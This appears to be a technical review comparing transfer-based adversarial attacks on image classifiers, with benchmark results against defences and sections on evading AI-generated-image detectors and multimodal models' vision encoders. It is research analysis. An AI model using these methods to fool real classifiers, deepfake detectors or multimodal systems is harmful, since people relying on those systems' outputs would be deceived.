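In the SAFER paper, the best target layer depended on whether the victim was adversarially trained. As the target layer in Inception-v3 moved deeper, transfer at first improved on all victims. Beyond Conv4a, a convolution shortly before the first Inception block, success began to fall slightly on the adversarially trained victims. Beyond Mix6a, the fourth Inception block, it fell sharply on all victims. The paper uses Mix5b, the first Inception block, as a compromise. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence can't pick the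 ideal layer, but a reasonable middle layer loses little transfer.

Layer choice may also explain FIA's 10-point loss on Inception-ResNet-v2. FIA attacked Conv4a, which comes before all of that network's Inception blocks, so nearly the whole network lies between the attacked features and the output. NRDM and FDA attacked the same layer and also had their lowest surrogate scores on this network. None of these experiments varied the layer on Inception-ResNet-v2, so the network itself could be the cause.

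### ILPD works even at the first layer

ILPD is far less sensitive to depth. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* varied the point at which ResNet-50 is split into lower and upper parts, starting at the stem (the network's first layer) and moving up one building block at a time. ILPD's average success rate on ImageNet was above 53% at each of the first eleven positions, up to the third block of the third stage. It also beat ILA++, NAA and LinBP at every position, by the largest margins at early ones. On CIFAR-10, ILPD also came first at every position tested in VGG-19.

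ILPD had a success rate of 53.12% when applied only at the stem, compared with 57.06% at the layer used for the main results and 22.36% for I-FGSM. Almost nine-tenths of the gain over I-FGSM therefore came without attacking any deep features.

The mathematics of a linear layer helps to explain this. If h were exactly linear, then

h(x) + (1/γ)(h(x′) − h(x)) = h(x + (x′ − x)/γ).

If the layers up to the attacked one were linear, shrinking the feature perturbation would be the same as shrinking the pixel perturbation. ResNet-50's stem starts with a convolution, which is linear, so ILPD at the stem is close to an ordinary output attack that computes its gradients on a nearly clean image. Such an attack uses every layer's features through backpropagation but doesn't target any particular layer.

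This makes it hard to attribute ILPD's success to features that all networks share at a particular depth. The gradient explanation fits better, since keeping the surrogate's prediction closer to correct can help whichever layer the decay is applied to. The fresh noise that ILPD adds to the clean image at every step may also help, again at any layer.

The contrast also suggests why ILA, FIA and NAA need a middle layer. Each fixes a direction in feature space before the main run and so replaces the upper layers with one weighted sum. At an early layer, that sum replaces almost the entire network. ILPD instead recomputes the direction through the real upper layers at each step. This difference supports the second of Huang and colleagues' factors more than the view that early features are unsuitable targets. The evidence is not conclusive, because with heavy decay ILPD's direction also changes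 little from step to step, apart from the noise.

### How much of the lost strength is avoidable?

FDA scores much higher on the surrogate in its original form, which attacks every nonlinear layer at once. Ganeshan and colleagues ran it with a budget of 4 and five steps, and fooled Inception-v3 on 99.80% of the images and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 99.60%. Wang, Guo and colleagues' single-layer version reached only 81.3% and 78.3%, despite having four times the budget and twice as many steps. The restriction to one layer is the most likely cause, though differences in implementation could also have contributed.

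The original FDA even beat PGD on some surrogates. On PNASNet-Large, a very deep network, FDA succeeded on 99.0% of the images and PGD on 92.6%. PGD succeeded on 94.18% with Inception-ResNet-v2. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results on deep networks to vanishing gradients, which a loss on intermediate layers can avoid. PGD did about 2 points better than FDA on both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. The attacks ran for only five steps, and a longer run might have removed FDA's advantage.

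ILA may have lost so little on ResNet-50 in Guo and colleagues' experiments because they used 100 steps. It fooled the surrogate on 99.94% of the images even with a budget of 4. Huang and colleagues used a similar budget on CIFAR-10 but only ten steps for ILA's second run, and ILA lost about 4 points on ResNet-18. The budget therefore can't explain the difference, but the networks and datasets also differed. Running ILA for 10 steps and then for 100 on the same surrogate and layer would test the effect of run length directly.

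SAFER reports a feature attack that was stronger on most of its surrogates and on the victim. The experiment attacked Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-152 together and held out Inception-ResNet-v2 as an ordinary victim.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 69.8% |
| FIA | 94.6% | 88.8% | 97.8% | 83.7% |
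| SAFER | 97.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% | 90.5% |

MI-FGSM combined the three networks' logits, while the feature attacks averaged the networks' losses, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result shows that better transfer doesn't always reduce success on the surrogate. MI-FGSM doesn't reach the highest possible output loss in ten steps, so a different objective could do better on the surrogates too.

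A surrogate score well below 100% is thus more often a sign of an unsuitable layer, a poor guide or too few steps than of a trade-off with transfer. Even FIA's low score on Inception-ResNet-v2, where it transferred well, does not appear to reflect such a trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the same layer of that network with NAA, the surrogate score was 93.0%, compared with 88.7% in their rerun of FIA, and NAA also transferred slightly better to all three ordinary victims.

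## Do feature objectives work for chosen labels and for other kinds of model?

A targeted attack must make the model predict one particular label, and suppressing the true class does not ensure that. Wang, Guo and colleagues designed FIA to strengthen any activation that opposes the correct label, whichever other label it supports.

Suppose three activations respond to fur, ears and wheels, with values (5, 3, 0). The logit for "dog" is fur plus half of ears, the logit for "cat" is 0.4 times fur plus ears, and the logit for "truck" is twice wheels. The logits are then 6.5, 5.0 and 0. Lowering fur to 2 changes them to 3.5, 3.8 and 0, so the prediction becomes "cat". This doesn't help an attacker who wants "truck" to raise its logit, because the wheel activation has no weight in the "dog" logit and so FIA never raises it. With fur at 2, the wheel activation would have to exceed 1.9 for "truck"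 to win.

### Aiming at a whole class

The Activation Attack of 2019 aimed at a chosen label by matching the features of one image from that class, but only 2.6% of its ImageNet examples were classified as that label. Matching a single photograph of a truck also copies the photograph's background and angle. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single image with a model of the class. Its method, the feature distribution attack, is different from the Feature Disruptive Attack, which is also abbreviated FDA.

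The attacker first trains a small classifier on the surrogate's feature maps at one layer, leaving the surrogate itself unchanged. This classifier estimates the probability p that a feature map comes from an image of the chosen class. Ten momentum steps then change the image to maximise

p(target | h(x′)) + η · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ / ‖h(x)‖₂.

The second term rewards distance from the clean features. Its gradient in feature space points along the feature perturbation, so it enlarges the movement towards the target that the first term began, much as ILA enlarges a baseline attack's perturbation. Inkawhich and colleagues set η to only one millionth. Because the sign step ignores the gradient's size, the second term presumably takes effect once the small classifier is almost certain of the target and the first term has hardly any gradient left.

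Another version drops the distance term and subtracts the true class's probability instead. The table shows both versions with ε = 16 and a target picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. "Error" is the share of images that received any wrong label, and "chosen" is the share that received the target.

| Objective | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19, error | Chosen | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121, error | Chosen |
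|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 48.6% | 1.4% | 44.3% | 2.9% |
| Target class only | 64.9% | 15.5% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| Target class, minus true class | 91.9% | 21.7% | 87.3% | 15.9% |
| Target class, plus distance | 81.2% | 29.0% | 82.6% | 24.3% |

Suppressing the true class caused the most errors, but the distance term produced the chosen label more often. Attacks on early layers also caused many errors but rarely produced the chosen label. The best targeted results came from layers well inside the network.

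VGG-19 was a poor surrogate for targeted attacks. In a smaller test with ten classes, the best attack from VGG-19 produced the chosen label 2.3% of the time on average, compared with 18% from ResNet-50 and 34% from DenseNet-121. In FIA's untargeted results, by contrast, VGG-16 was the best surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues found that VGG-19 separates the classes less clearly in its hidden layers, which would make it harder to aim at one of them.

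A second paper by largely the same group, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, applied the objective to several layers at once and added the ordinary output loss for the target. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the results were as follows:

| Attack | Chosen label |
|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 3.0% |
| One hidden layer | 19.4% |
| Five hidden layers | 38.6% |
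| One hidden layer and the output | 40.3% |
| Five hidden layers and the output | 57.9% |

Adding the output loss, which untargeted feature attacks often drop, doubled the success rate of the single-layer attack. Without it, even the surrogate often fails to give the altered image the chosen label. Inkawhich and colleagues picked the five layers by testing on this same pair of networks, so the 57.9% success rate is somewhat inflated. With the same layers, the full attack still reached 43.5% on VGG-16 and 51.6% on ResNet-152, but only 22.9% on MobileNet-v2.

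### Different training images and different labels

Inkawhich and colleagues also tested attacks without the usual advantage of training the surrogate and the victim on the same images. They built two 15-class datasets from ImageNet that share ten labels but no images. Attacks made on a ResNet-50 trained on one set caused a DenseNet-121 trained on the other to predict the chosen label 63.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% for targeted MI-FGSM. These rates are not comparable with the 1,000-label results because the victim had only 15 possible labels.

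The output loss stopped helping when the surrogate covered all 1,000 classes and the victim covered only 15. In one such test, the five-layer attack succeeded on 36.3% of images with the output loss and 45.5% without it, so the hidden features evidently remained useful. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's to be a useful guide.

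Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues went further in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, using a surrogate and a victim with no labels in common. If the surrogate has no "snake" class, the attack targets a related class it does have, such as "lizard". The researchers matched the classes by recording how the victim labelled ordinary images from the surrogate's dataset. Because this matching used the victim's outputs, the experiment is not a pure transfer attack, although most of the matches were intuitive enough to guess.

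Success depended heavily on the pair of classes. Averaged over six victim models, aiming at "lizard" produced "snake" 56.5% of the time, and aiming at small vehicles produced "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time. Aiming at "boat" produced "large vehicle" only 2.1% of the time, even though the victims tended to label ordinary boats as large vehicles. A victim can therefore confuse two classes even when aiming at one doesn't reliably produce the other. Success also depended on the starting image. Aiming at "lizard" produced "snake" for 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

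The same approach worked between ImageNet networks and networks that recognise 365 kinds of place. Aiming at "mountain tent" produced "campsite" in 59.5% of cases, but aiming at "geyser" produced "hot spring" in only 6.6%. Targeted MI-FGSM reached 2.0% and 0.1% on these pairs, respectively.

### Clean Feature Mixup: making the attack harder on the surrogate

Training a classifier for every class and layer is laborious. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, avoid it by keeping an output objective, the target label's logit, and disturbing the features on the way there. Their method, Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), stores the features of a batch of clean images and mixes them into those of the adversarial image:

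h′ = (1 − α) ⊙ h(x′) + α ⊙ h(z).

Here z is a clean image drawn at random from the batch, and α is a random mixing ratio between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel. CFM applies this mixing at deeper convolutional layers and at fully connected layers, each with a 10% probability per pass.

The mixing pulls the prediction back towards the true label when z is the image's own clean version, and towards another class when z is a different image. Byun and colleagues argue that a perturbation must therefore use many features, because the mixing may suppress any one of them. For example, suppose one attack raises channel 1 by 8 and another raises channels 1 to 4 by 2 each. If α is 0.75 for channel 1 and 0 for the rest, the first attack keeps a total rise of 2 and the second keeps 6.5.

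With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding CFM to a baseline attack that used momentum, random resizing and shifted copies raised the average targeted success rate on nine other convolutional networks from 44.0% to 72.0%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average rose from 4.9% to 32.9%. The attack took 3.72 seconds per image with CFM and 3.29 without it. Targeted success remained low on networks with a very different design. From ResNet-50, CFM succeeded on only 4.3% of images against ViT, a vision transformer.

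Byun and colleagues tested which parts of CFM matter, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten difficult victims. The full method averaged 61.9%. Mixing in only the image's own clean features gave 55.7%, and Admix, which mixes images at the pixel level, gave 37.0%. Replacing the stored clean features with those of other images under attack gave 59.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the interference itself, and using clean features adds less than 3 points. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) builds on this idea by combining clean features with learned disturbances that adapt to the attack.

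### Fine-tuning towards the target

FIA's weights can also serve a targeted attack if they include a term for the chosen label. Zeng, Chen and Peng, in *TA feature FT*, take a finished targeted example and adjust it for ten more steps in feature space. The weights are

Δ̄(target label, adversarial image) − β · Δ̄(true label, clean image),

where each Δ̄ is an aggregate gradient, as in FIA, and β is 0.2. The attack maximises the weighted sum of the features. The first part of the formula supplies what FIA lacks, the push towards the wheels in the truck example. It uses the adversarial image, presumably because a clean photograph of a dog contains few truck features to find.

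Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared this fine-tuning with a targeted version of ILA, whose guide comes from a targeted attack. They tested five baselines, including one that optimises cross-entropy and the Logit attack, which optimises the target's logit directly. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the targeted success rates for these two were as follows:

| Baseline | Alone | With ILA | With fine-tuning | With averaged fine-tuning |
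|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.5% | 41.1% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Logit | 61.9% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 69.3% |

Both feature methods helped the weak baseline a lot and the strong one only a little. The last column gives results for averaging the images produced during fine-tuning instead of keeping only the final one. Zeng and colleagues found that these images circle the edge of a region where images transfer well, and that their average lies nearer its centre. The averaged version also masks patches instead of single pixels and smooths the weights, so averaging may not account for the whole improvement.

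VGG was again a weak surrogate for attacks that aim for a chosen label. Without fine-tuning, the Logit attack succeeded against ResNet-50 10.2% of the time when the adversarial examples were made on VGG-16, compared with 42.6% when they were made on DenseNet-121.

### Targeted scores in the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran several of these methods on a ResNet-50 surrogate with the same budget. Their averages cover 13 models and defences, including the surrogate itself, and this inflates the average of any attack that works well only on the surrogate. The last column excludes the surrogate.

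| Attack | Surrogate | Published average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| BFA | 24.8% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| ILPD | 14.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

BFA and ILPD are among the strongest untargeted feature attacks, but here they rarely produced the chosen label even on the surrogate. Their low averages are therefore weak evidence about whether their features transfer. ILPD's decay may be the problem. With γ at 10, the upper layers receive features that are 90% clean, so a tenth of the perturbation has to move the prediction to one specific label, whereas in an untargeted attack it only has to make the correct label less likely.

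Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat those on logits, but in their results feature-space fine-tuning scored below the Logit attack. CFM did win clearly, but its objective is still the target class's logit, which it computes from altered features.

The comparison between fine-tuning and Logit is also doubtful. Zeng, Chen and Peng describe fine-tuning as an add-on whose strength depends mainly on the baseline, and reject ranking it against complete attacks. The Logit run looks weak too, because it succeeded on only 57.2% of images on its own surrogate, while the logit-based baselines in Byun and colleagues' experiments exceeded 97% on their own ResNet-50 surrogate.

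CFM succeeded on 54.2% of images against a defence that removes noise using the network's own features, but on less than 1% against each of the other four defences tested.

### Generators trained on feature losses

All of these attacks optimise one image at a time. A perturbation generator is a network that, once trained, produces the perturbation for each image in a single pass. A feature objective can serve as its training loss. Gu and colleagues describe a 2021 generator, LTP, that is trained to maximise the distance between the clean and adversarial feature maps at one layer, which is NRDM's objective.

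LTP had the highest untargeted average of the seven generation-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark, at 75.1%. CDTP, a generator that learns from the output instead of features, averaged 69.6%. Nearly all of LTP's lead came from vision transformers, and it did slightly worse than CDTP against four of the five defences. Undirected distance was unreliable for attacks on single images. It may work better for a generator because one network has to perturb many training images and can't exploit the peculiarities of each, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

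DSVA, another generator in the benchmark, uses global and local features from transformers trained without labels. It averaged 58.5%. Its 56.3% on ViT was the best of the seven, but it reached only 15.3% against the NRP defence.

For chosen labels, M3D was the best generator in the benchmark, averaging 46.8% compared with 37.7% for CFM. M3D trains against two classifiers at once and penalises disagreement between them, rather than relying on a feature loss. TTP, which matches the output distribution of images from the target class, averaged 29.9%.

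Zeng and colleagues also compared TTP with attacks that used averaged fine-tuning, on ten target classes. TTP beat the best of these attacks at ε = 16, 64.9% to 60.9%, but trailed at ε = 8, 29.5% to 33.0%. They attribute the reversal to TTP's reliance on visible patterns from the target class, which need a larger perturbation budget. TTP also needs a separate generator for each pair of surrogate and target label.

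### Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images has only two labels, real and synthetic, and may rely on faint traces left by the image generator instead of on the objects shown. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked whether importance weights still help attacks transfer in this setting. Their method, DuFIA, averages two sets of weights, one from dimmed copies of the image and one from copies with randomly altered frequencies (the balance between broad shapes and fine detail).

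DuFIA's adversarial images, made on one detector, lowered the accuracy of all five others tested, but MI-FGSM came within 2 percentage points of it on four. On the fifth, DRCT, accuracy fell to 37.6% under DuFIA, 40.4% under FIA and 51.7% under MI-FGSM. Most of DuFIA's advantage over MI-FGSM there came from FIA's weighting, and the frequency information added about 3 points. Two of the other detectors were only about 60% accurate before any attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test, so results on them could show little difference between the methods.

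Zhu and colleagues also mapped which frequencies influence each detector and found that the detectors rely on different ones. They added the random frequency changes to reduce this mismatch.

### Vision encoders in multimodal models

Multimodal language models describe images and answer questions about them, using features that a vision encoder extracts from the image. An attack on such a model has no fixed list of target labels. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a second image as the target and ask whether matching its intermediate features as well as its final ones improves transfer. Sabour and colleagues also matched features, but with one network instead of several surrogate encoders.

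The feature signal is the similarity between the features of the altered and target images. The method favours intermediate layers whose gradients agree with those of the final layer, and ignores the parts of the image that match worst. Wang, Ma and colleagues report better targeted transfer than seven earlier attacks across twelve victim models, six open and six commercial. A language model judged success by comparing the victim's descriptions of the two images, so the test measures similarity in meaning rather than a match to an exact label.

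The method uses intermediate layers and also changes the level of detail at which it presents the target image, so the comparison with earlier attacks does not isolate the effect of the layers. One surrogate also belongs to the same model family as two of the open victim models, which probably made those two easier to attack.

### Do shared features explain all of these results?

The feature distribution attack provides the most direct evidence that feature objectives can work for chosen labels. Inkawhich and colleagues trained their small classifiers on the layers of both the surrogate and victim networks, then measured how much each attack raised the target class's probability at each layer. Targeted MI-FGSM raised it in the surrogate's last layers but not reliably in the victim's, while the best feature attacks raised it throughout both networks. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the rise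 in the victims peaked at about 40 percentage points, compared with about 80 for the other two surrogates, which is consistent with VGG-19's poor targeted scores.

The same measurements show that an untargeted attack can succeed without changing features that identify a class. Attacks on the earliest layers caused many errors, even though they raised the target's probability mainly in early layers and the effect faded with depth. Inkawhich and colleagues infer that the disturbance grows as it passes through the network, but not towards any particular class. Huang and colleagues had suggested that later layers dampen an early disturbance. Both could be right if the size of the disturbance and its direction behave differently.

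CFM's results fit an overfitting explanation better. CFM succeeds mostly by preventing the perturbation from relying on a few of the surrogate's features, and it doesn't select features that networks share. The resulting perturbation may well use more shared features, but Byun and colleagues did not measure this.

The results on detectors are harder to explain. If importance weights work by finding shared features, they should help little between detectors that rely on different frequencies, and they did help little on most of the victims. But RINE, the most accurate of the five, fell from 86.1% to 38.6% accuracy under MI-FGSM alone and to 37.7% under DuFIA. RINE clearly shares weaknesses with the surrogate, and MI-FGSM, which attacks the output, exploited them almost as well as DuFIA, which weights the features.

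## How do the methods compare under the same conditions?

These attacks can't be ranked using results from separate papers, because a change of surrogate or implementation can move a success rate by tens of points. A ranking requires running every attack on the same surrogate, with the same images and the same budget. The most extensive attempt is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, who tested 17 untargeted attacks with new objectives alongside dozens of other transfer attacks.

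### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark uses a standard ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 images, apparently the same set as in FIA's original experiments. Each untargeted attack has a budget of 16 out of 255 and takes ten steps of 1.6. Attacks with a new objective keep MI-FGSM's update rule unless their designers changed it. The surrogate is ResNet-50. The other standard models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). There are also five defences:

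- AT is an adversarially trained classifier.
- HGD removes noise from the image with a network whose training loss depends on the classifier's features or logits.
- RS is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies.
- NRP cleans the image with a network trained to restore its deep features.
- DiffPure adds some noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

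The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column is the average over the seven standard victims and five defences, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 33.1 |
| ILA | 98.7 | 68.7 | 12.8 | 40.0 | 16.2 | 27.1 | 52.5 | 11.3 | 34.5 |
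| FIA | 98.0 | 71.2 | 12.6 | 41.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 58.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 61.6 | 19.5 | 40.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 52.7 | 12.6 | 36.9 |
| ILPD | 97.9 | 87.4 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 32.5 | 66.3 | 28.1 | 59.6 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 97.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 32.2 | 79.5 | 22.2 | 66.8 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 | 68.9 |

ILA, FIA and NAA beat MI-FGSM by less than 4 points on average, while ILPD, P2FA and BFA beat it by 26 to 36. ILA and FIA improve transfer to VGG-16 by 11 and 13 points, but they score about 2 points below MI-FGSM on ViT. With a sample of 1,000 images, that 2-point gap could be due to chance.

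BFA and P2FA perform similarly, and which one leads depends on the victim models. P2FA does better on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, while BFA does better on ViT and PiT. They are within a point of each other on the other three standard victims. BFA leads overall, mostly because of its results against the defences, especially HGD.

Wang, Ge and colleagues print averages that include the surrogate, and some don't match the rows they summarise. The printed averages for ILA and FIA are 37.7% and 38.6%, but their rows average 39.4% and 41.0%. This affects how they rank against the MI-FGSM baseline, which averages 38.3%. ILA is worse than the baseline and FIA is level with it by the printed averages, but both are slightly better when the averages are recalculated from the rows.

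### Why is FIA's lead so small?

In FIA's own paper, its average lead over MI-FGSM ranged from 12 to 37 points, depending on the surrogate. The lead was 23 points with ResNet-152, the surrogate most similar to ResNet-50. In the benchmark, FIA leads MI-FGSM by an average of only 5 points across the seven standard victim models.

The choice of victims explains part of the change. The FIA paper tested only convolutional networks, and in the benchmark FIA leads by 9.5 points on the three convolutional victims but by only 1.9 on the four transformers. That leaves a gap of about 13 points between FIA's lead on the benchmark's convolutional victims and its lead in the FIA paper's own results with ResNet-152. The budget, the number of steps and the baseline are the same in both tests, so they can't explain the rest.

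The surrogate's architecture probably doesn't explain the rest, because FIA did far better with ResNet-50 as the surrogate in the *SMP-Attack* supplement. However, two networks called ResNet-50 can have different weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that torchvision, a widely used library of trained models, has updated its ResNets with more robust versions trained with stronger data augmentation, and they recommend the newer weights for future tests. If the two experiments used different versions, the importance weights FIA computes could have differed, but no experiment has compared FIA on both.

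The choice of attacked layer is another possible cause, since FIA, unlike MI-FGSM, requires one and works best with a layer in the middle of the network. RPA's results suggest that some setting of this kind in the benchmark was unfavourable to FIA. RPA changes only FIA's masks, and in the *SMP-Attack* supplement it beat FIA by about 6 points on ResNet-50. In the benchmark it averages 65.3% on the seven standard victims, 26 points more than FIA. Better masks could explain some of this lead, but it would be surprising if they alone made it four times as large as in the supplement.

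Other early feature attacks also do worse in the benchmark than elsewhere. The regression guide of Li, Guo and Chen transferred better than ILA's guide in their experiments, but in the benchmark it fools VGG-16 on 63.6% of the images, compared with 68.7% for ILA. In the ILPD paper, NAA fooled VGG-19 on 83% of the images with half the benchmark's budget, but it ran for 100 steps instead of ten, which may have mattered more than the budget. The benchmark's default update rule, MI-FGSM, may partly explain ILA's weaker results, because it produced worse guides than I-FGSM in earlier tests.

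The benchmark is therefore better evidence about these particular implementations, at ten steps, than about the best that each objective can do.

### How much of the gain survives a defence?

BFA raises the success rate on VGG-16 from MI-FGSM's 57.9% to 94.1%, but on the adversarially trained model only from 40.6% to 44.6%. The 40.6% overstates MI-FGSM's effect, because the benchmark also counts images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. These mistakes probably account for most of the 40.6%, and adversarially trained models tend to make more of them than ordinary models do. I-FGSM, which barely transfers to most models, scores 39.7% on the same adversarially trained model, and one-step FGSM scores 40.0%.

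Randomised smoothing shows the same pattern. BFA scores 33.0% and I-FGSM 26.2%, a gap of 6.8 points, compared with 58 points on VGG-16.

HGD gives far less protection against the stronger attacks. I-FGSM succeeds on 5.9% of the images and MI-FGSM on 17.9%, but BFA succeeds on 78.0%, not far below its 84.8% on undefended Inception-v3. An evaluator who tested HGD only with a baseline attack would greatly overestimate its protection. Against NRP, BFA and P2FA succeed about 21 percentage points more often than MI-FGSM, while ILA does worse than the baseline.

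Attacks rank differently against DiffPure than against ordinary victims. The three best feature attacks, ILPD, BFA and P2FA, each succeed on fewer than 30% of the images. TIM, an older attack on the output loss that smooths each gradient with a Gaussian filter, succeeds on 32.3%, although it only matches MI-FGSM on VGG-16, at 57.9%. A patch-based version of I-FGSM, which spreads part of each step over neighbouring pixels, reaches 38.3% against DiffPure. TIM and the patch-based attack both produce smoother perturbations than ordinary sign steps do, and DiffPure may be less able to remove them.

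Transfer attacks can achieve more than these small gains on AT and RS. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained model and 85.7% on RS with the same budget. Feature objectives on an ordinary ResNet-50 evidently fail to exploit much of the weakness in these defences.

### TA-Bench: the same objectives with a stronger baseline

An attack can look good because the baseline is weak. Li and colleagues tested this in TA-Bench, their 2023 benchmark, by running feature objectives first with plain I-FGSM and then with a much stronger optimiser. They used 5,000 images that every victim classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 8 and 100 steps. The ten models were five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each served in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. For each surrogate, they tuned each attack's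 settings on 500 separate images.

The stronger optimiser keeps the ordinary output loss but randomly changes the image before computing each gradient. It adds uniform noise, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it. It also uses a form of momentum that looks ahead along the previous gradient. Li and colleagues found this combination by searching through many. Like I-FGSM, it computes one gradient per step, so its strength doesn't come from averaging several.

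The table gives the victims' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer. Each figure also averages over all ten surrogates.

| Objective | With I-FGSM | With the stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Output loss only | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| TAP | 91.25% | 51.54% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

ILA++, FIA and NAA all clearly improve the attack when used with I-FGSM. With the stronger optimiser, ILA++ adds less than a point, NAA makes little difference, and FIA and TAP make the attack worse by about 12 and 9 points. The random changes to the image improve the attack far more on their own than any feature objective does with I-FGSM.

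The results are similar with ResNet-50 alone as the surrogate. Under I-FGSM, FIA was the best feature objective and lowered the victims' accuracy from 87.79% to 68.48%. The stronger optimiser lowered it to 35.70% without a feature objective, 38.22% with FIA and 38.04% with NAA. FIA weakened the attack most on newer surrogates. On EfficientNetV2-M, for example, adding FIA to the stronger optimiser raised the victims' accuracy from 52.98% to 76.93%.

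Combining feature objectives with random image changes may add little because both reduce overfitting to the surrogate. This would explain the lack of a gain, but not why FIA did worse. FIA's fixed weights might fit the randomly altered images poorly, but TA-Bench doesn't test this. A badly chosen layer is a less likely cause here than in the 2026 benchmark because of the tuning.

There were exceptions. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, TAP lowered the victims' accuracy from 33.64% to 27.26% even with the stronger optimiser. On VGG-19, ILA++ lowered it from 48.33% to 44.77%. In the FIA paper, combining FIA's weights with several changes to the input also improved transfer from Inception-v3. A feature objective can therefore improve a strong attack, depending on the objective and the surrogate.

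TA-Bench is older than BFA and P2FA and doesn't include ILPD. ILPD passed a milder version of the test in its own paper, where it greatly improved an attack that uses random resizing and padding. Nobody has run BFA or P2FA with TA-Bench's optimiser.

The undirected objectives performed poorly on average, even with I-FGSM. Victim accuracy was 91.58% with NRDM, the same as with the output loss, and 94.72% with FDA. NRDM did help when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, lowering victim accuracy to 82.19%, but it weakened the attack with most of the newer surrogates.

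The choice of surrogate affected the results more than most of the objectives did. With the stronger optimiser and the output loss alone, the victims' accuracy ranged from 32.74% with ViT-B as the surrogate to 58.62% with Inception-v3. Li and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. The 2026 benchmark tests feature objectives only with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so its ranking may not hold for an attacker who uses a transformer. For attacks that combine several surrogates and also query the victim, *TransferBench* argues that earlier tests neglected both the choice of surrogates and robust victims.

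### A later test of BFA, P2FA and ILPD

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (March 2026) compared the newest feature attacks with a different method, using three surrogates and a nominal budget of 16. The table shows the average attack success rate on the other eight standard models, again excluding the surrogate. MFAA, a recent attack, combines gradients from several layers, working from deep to shallow.

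| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-152 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFAA | 63.4% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| ILPD | 71.5% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| P2FA | 81.3% | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| BFA | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.2% |

With ResNet-50 as the source model, the results for ILPD, P2FA and BFA are within 5 points of the benchmark's on every model that both tests include. This agreement makes it less likely that the attacks were run incorrectly. It is weaker evidence that the code follows the original methods, because both groups may have used the same public implementations.

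The other surrogates change the ranking. P2FA is slightly ahead of BFA on ResNet-152 but almost 13 points behind it on VGG-16, where ILPD and BFA are about equal. P2FA's second place in the benchmark therefore depends on using a surrogate on which it performs well. ILPD's average varies by about 5 points across the three surrogates, compared with 12 for BFA and 26 for P2FA.

This test also confirms that these attacks gain little against some defences. With ResNet-50 as the source model, BFA and P2FA both had a 44.8% success rate on the adversarially trained model, compared with 40.9% for GI-FGSM, a momentum attack on the output loss. Switching the source to ResNet-152 raised BFA's rate against DiffPure from 26.9% to 39.3%, but its rate on the adversarially trained model barely changed, at 45.0%.

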